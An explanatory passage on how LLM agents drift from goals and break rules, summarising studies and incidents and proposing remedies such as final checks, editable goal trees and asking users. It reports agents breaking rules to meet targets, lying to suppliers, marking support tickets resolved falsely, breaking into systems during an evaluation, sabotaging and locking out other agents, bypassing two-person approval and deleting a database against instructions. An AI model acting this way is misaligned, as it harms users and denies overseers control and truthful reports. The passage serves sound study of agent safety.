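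An agent that spends a long time on a subgoal may not return properly to the original goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated stock trading. Each agent had a goal in its standing instructions. The researchers then exposed it to competing objectives or had it pursue a temporary goal before returning to the original one.

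All the agents drifted from their goals to some extent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could keep to its goal for up to 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted at every length tested. Agents drifted more the longer they had pursued an instrumental goal (one that is only a means to another). Careful instructions reduced the drift considerably.

The agents drifted from the original goal more by failing to act than by making bad trades. In particular, they kept stocks that did not fit the goal. A reviewer could approve every trade and still miss this, because a list of trades does not include the sales the agents failed to make.

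These models are from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most newer models resist direct pressure to abandon their goal in a simulation where they had to maximise a hedge fund's profits, but that material already in an agent's context could still undermine the goal.

### Keeping the goal and breaking the rules

An agent can also cause harm by breaking a rule to reach its goal. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) has 40 scenarios in which an ordinary work task comes with a performance target that conflicts with the rules. It tests whether an agent that understands the rules will break them to improve its figures, even though nobody asks it to. Some of the shop-running agents did this when they lied to suppliers. One user in Mittal and colleagues' collection described a support agent that had to resolve customers' requests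 quickly and learned to mark them as resolved before the customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed.

*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) measured the effect of a related pressure, the instruction to keep going. Each task conflicted with a documented rule, so the agent had to either break the rule or stop before finishing. Across three models, agents broke the rule in 38.9% of cases under normal conditions and in 68.8% when the harness prompted them to persist. Developers encourage persistence because it improves results on long tasks, and the same harness also produced better solutions on a test of ability.

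This experiment used impossible tasks and no numerical target, so the percentages do not measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work. But an agent with a performance target can end up in the same position if it can't reach the target honestly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

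### Unstated limits and contradictory goals

Many limits are not written down. Anthropic gives the example of the request "buy me new shoes", which leaves out the size, the budget and when the buyer needs them. An agent could choose a pair, pay for it and arrange delivery without error, and the shoes could still not fit.

Anthropic also tested what happens when the goals themselves conflict. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. Each assignment made sense by itself, but no result could satisfy all three. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed.

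With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately getting in their way and began to sabotage each other's work. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up. In others, the agents realized that their instructions conflicted, agreed on a truce and asked for a human to intervene. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

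Even the better models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards. Asking who else was working on the program, and on whose instructions, would have been more useful than any further work on it.

### Two views of subgoals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that some subgoals are useful for almost any goal. An agent has to stay switched on to cure a disease or run a shop, and money and computing power help with both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed this argument, known as instrumental convergence. If it is right, a harmless goal is not enough to make an agent safe, because the agent may still compete with people for the means to achieve it.

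In 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that an agent that wants something only as a means should avoid damaging whatever else its plan needs. For example, someone who goes to the shop for cocoa to bake a cake has a reason not to smash the eggs on the way, because the cake needs eggs too.

The two views are compatible, since the first is about which subgoals an agent will adopt and the second is about how it should pursue them. Anthropic's test gives the first view some support, because many of the agents tried to get control of the same machine even though they had three different goals. But Mythos 5's truces show that this kind of conflict can be resolved. Many of the reported failures fit neither a grab for resources nor self-protection. For example, Antigravity gained nothing by deleting the user's files.

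An agent that behaved as Wentworth and Lorell describe would not cancel a tool that the rest of its plan depends on. But in Ritchie and colleagues' course-scheduling test, the model wrote down the rule about course levels, then broke it to fix one semester. The stock-trading agents also became worse at returning to their original goal after spending a long time on an instrumental one. These agents acted as if the subgoal had become a goal in itself. The argument is therefore better as a description of how agents should treat subgoals than of how they reliably do.

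It also assumes that the agent knows the rest of the plan. A subagent told only to "find $1,000 of savings" doesn't know which tools the other subagents need. Respecting the plan also protects only what the plan uses. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while trying out a booking system and could not put that person back. The plan didn't need the stranger's place in the queue, so an agent could respect the whole plan and still remove them.

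### Checking against the original request

One remedy is to keep the user's request available during every subtask and compare the result with it at the end. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that does both for everyday requests such as editing a slide presentation. The harness splits a request into as many as six subtasks, combines the results and has a model check them against the original wording. If something is missing, the agent repairs that part. In one run, a file error made the slide-editing subtask fail. After the check showed that the presentation was missing, the agent made it.

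They tested the harness on 104 tasks, with and without its two main parts:

| Version | Average score | Average minutes | Tasks with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither splitting nor a final check | 0.771 | 27.6 | 52 |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38.1 | 54 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 51 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 58 |

The final check raised the average score as much as splitting did, but added only about two minutes instead of ten. The comparison does not show how much keeping the request available helps, because it was available in all four versions.

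The check also missed a lot. With both parts switched on, 101 results passed, 6 of them after repairs, but only 58 of the 104 tasks got a perfect score. At least 43 results therefore passed the check but lost points with the benchmark's judge, which is also a language model. The same could happen in the subscription review, where the request mentions renewals and cancellations but not the integration. A recommendation that breaks the integration can still match the request.

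An agent's report may differ from what it did, so inspecting the outcome is safer. *ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026) describes a phone agent in which a large model sets subgoals, each with a completion condition, and a smaller model chooses what to tap or type. After the last subgoal, the large model compares the state of the phone with the original instruction and adds subgoals if anything is missing. Given plenty of time, the system completed 96.3% of its test tasks, compared with 92.8% for the best of ten other systems. It also chooses its actions differently from those systems, so the final check may account for only part of the difference.

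A review at the end comes too late if the agent has already done something it can't undo. An agent can add a missing expense to a phone later, but it can't restore files it has permanently deleted. It has to compare steps like deletion with the request before taking them.

### Agreeing on the goal and asking the user

Zhou proposes that the user and the agent agree on the goal before any work begins. In his OrchVis design, the software turns a request into a tree of goals that the user can edit. Each goal has conditions that software can check, some of them hard (they must hold) and others soft (they are desirable). During the work, OrchVis calculates a score for each goal:

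*S* = (hard conditions met / all hard conditions) + λ × (soft conditions met / all soft conditions)

The weight λ sets how much the soft conditions count. The score alone could be misleading, because with λ = 0.5, a plan that breaks one of five hard conditions but meets every soft one scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, while a plan that meets all the hard conditions and none of the soft ones scores 1. OrchVis also reports whether each goal has been achieved, and that result should take priority over the score. Zhou has not yet tested the design with users.

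Agreeing on the goal helps more with limits that the user remembers on seeing the tree, such as a shoe size, than with an integration that the agent discovers halfway through the work. The agent also may not follow the agreed plan. Departures from the expected plan were one of the most common complaints on Reddit.

The agent can also stop and ask when something comes up. Users seem to mind unnecessary questions much less than unauthorised actions. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, users rated asking too often at 1.93 on a five-point scale of seriousness and getting around a security control at 4.24.

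Wang and colleagues warn that a required approval can fail because the agent skips it, developers left it out for the one action that matters, or people approve everything without looking. It can also fail because the agent inherits the authority of the person who was supposed to be in control. Amazon's Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes. It then took a service offline for about 13 hours.

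A rule in the prompt is weaker still, because the agent weighs it against its other instructions. The coding agent Replit deleted a company's database after the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Limits on what the software permits are more dependable for irreversible actions. When no user is available, having the agent document its actions may also help, as this reduced rule-breaking in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*.

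For everything else, the agent can treat a question to the user like a research question and weigh the value of the answer against the interruption. Suppose cancelling the little-used tool saves $1,200 but has a 10% chance of causing $20,000 of damage. Cancelling without asking loses $800 on average, so without an answer the agent should keep the tool, which saves nothing. If a colleague can say whether anything depends on the tool, the agent can cancel it in the 90% of cases where nothing does, saving $1,080 on average. That is worth far more than a few minutes of the colleague's time. But an agent that hasn't considered that other tools might depend on this one will see no reason to ask.
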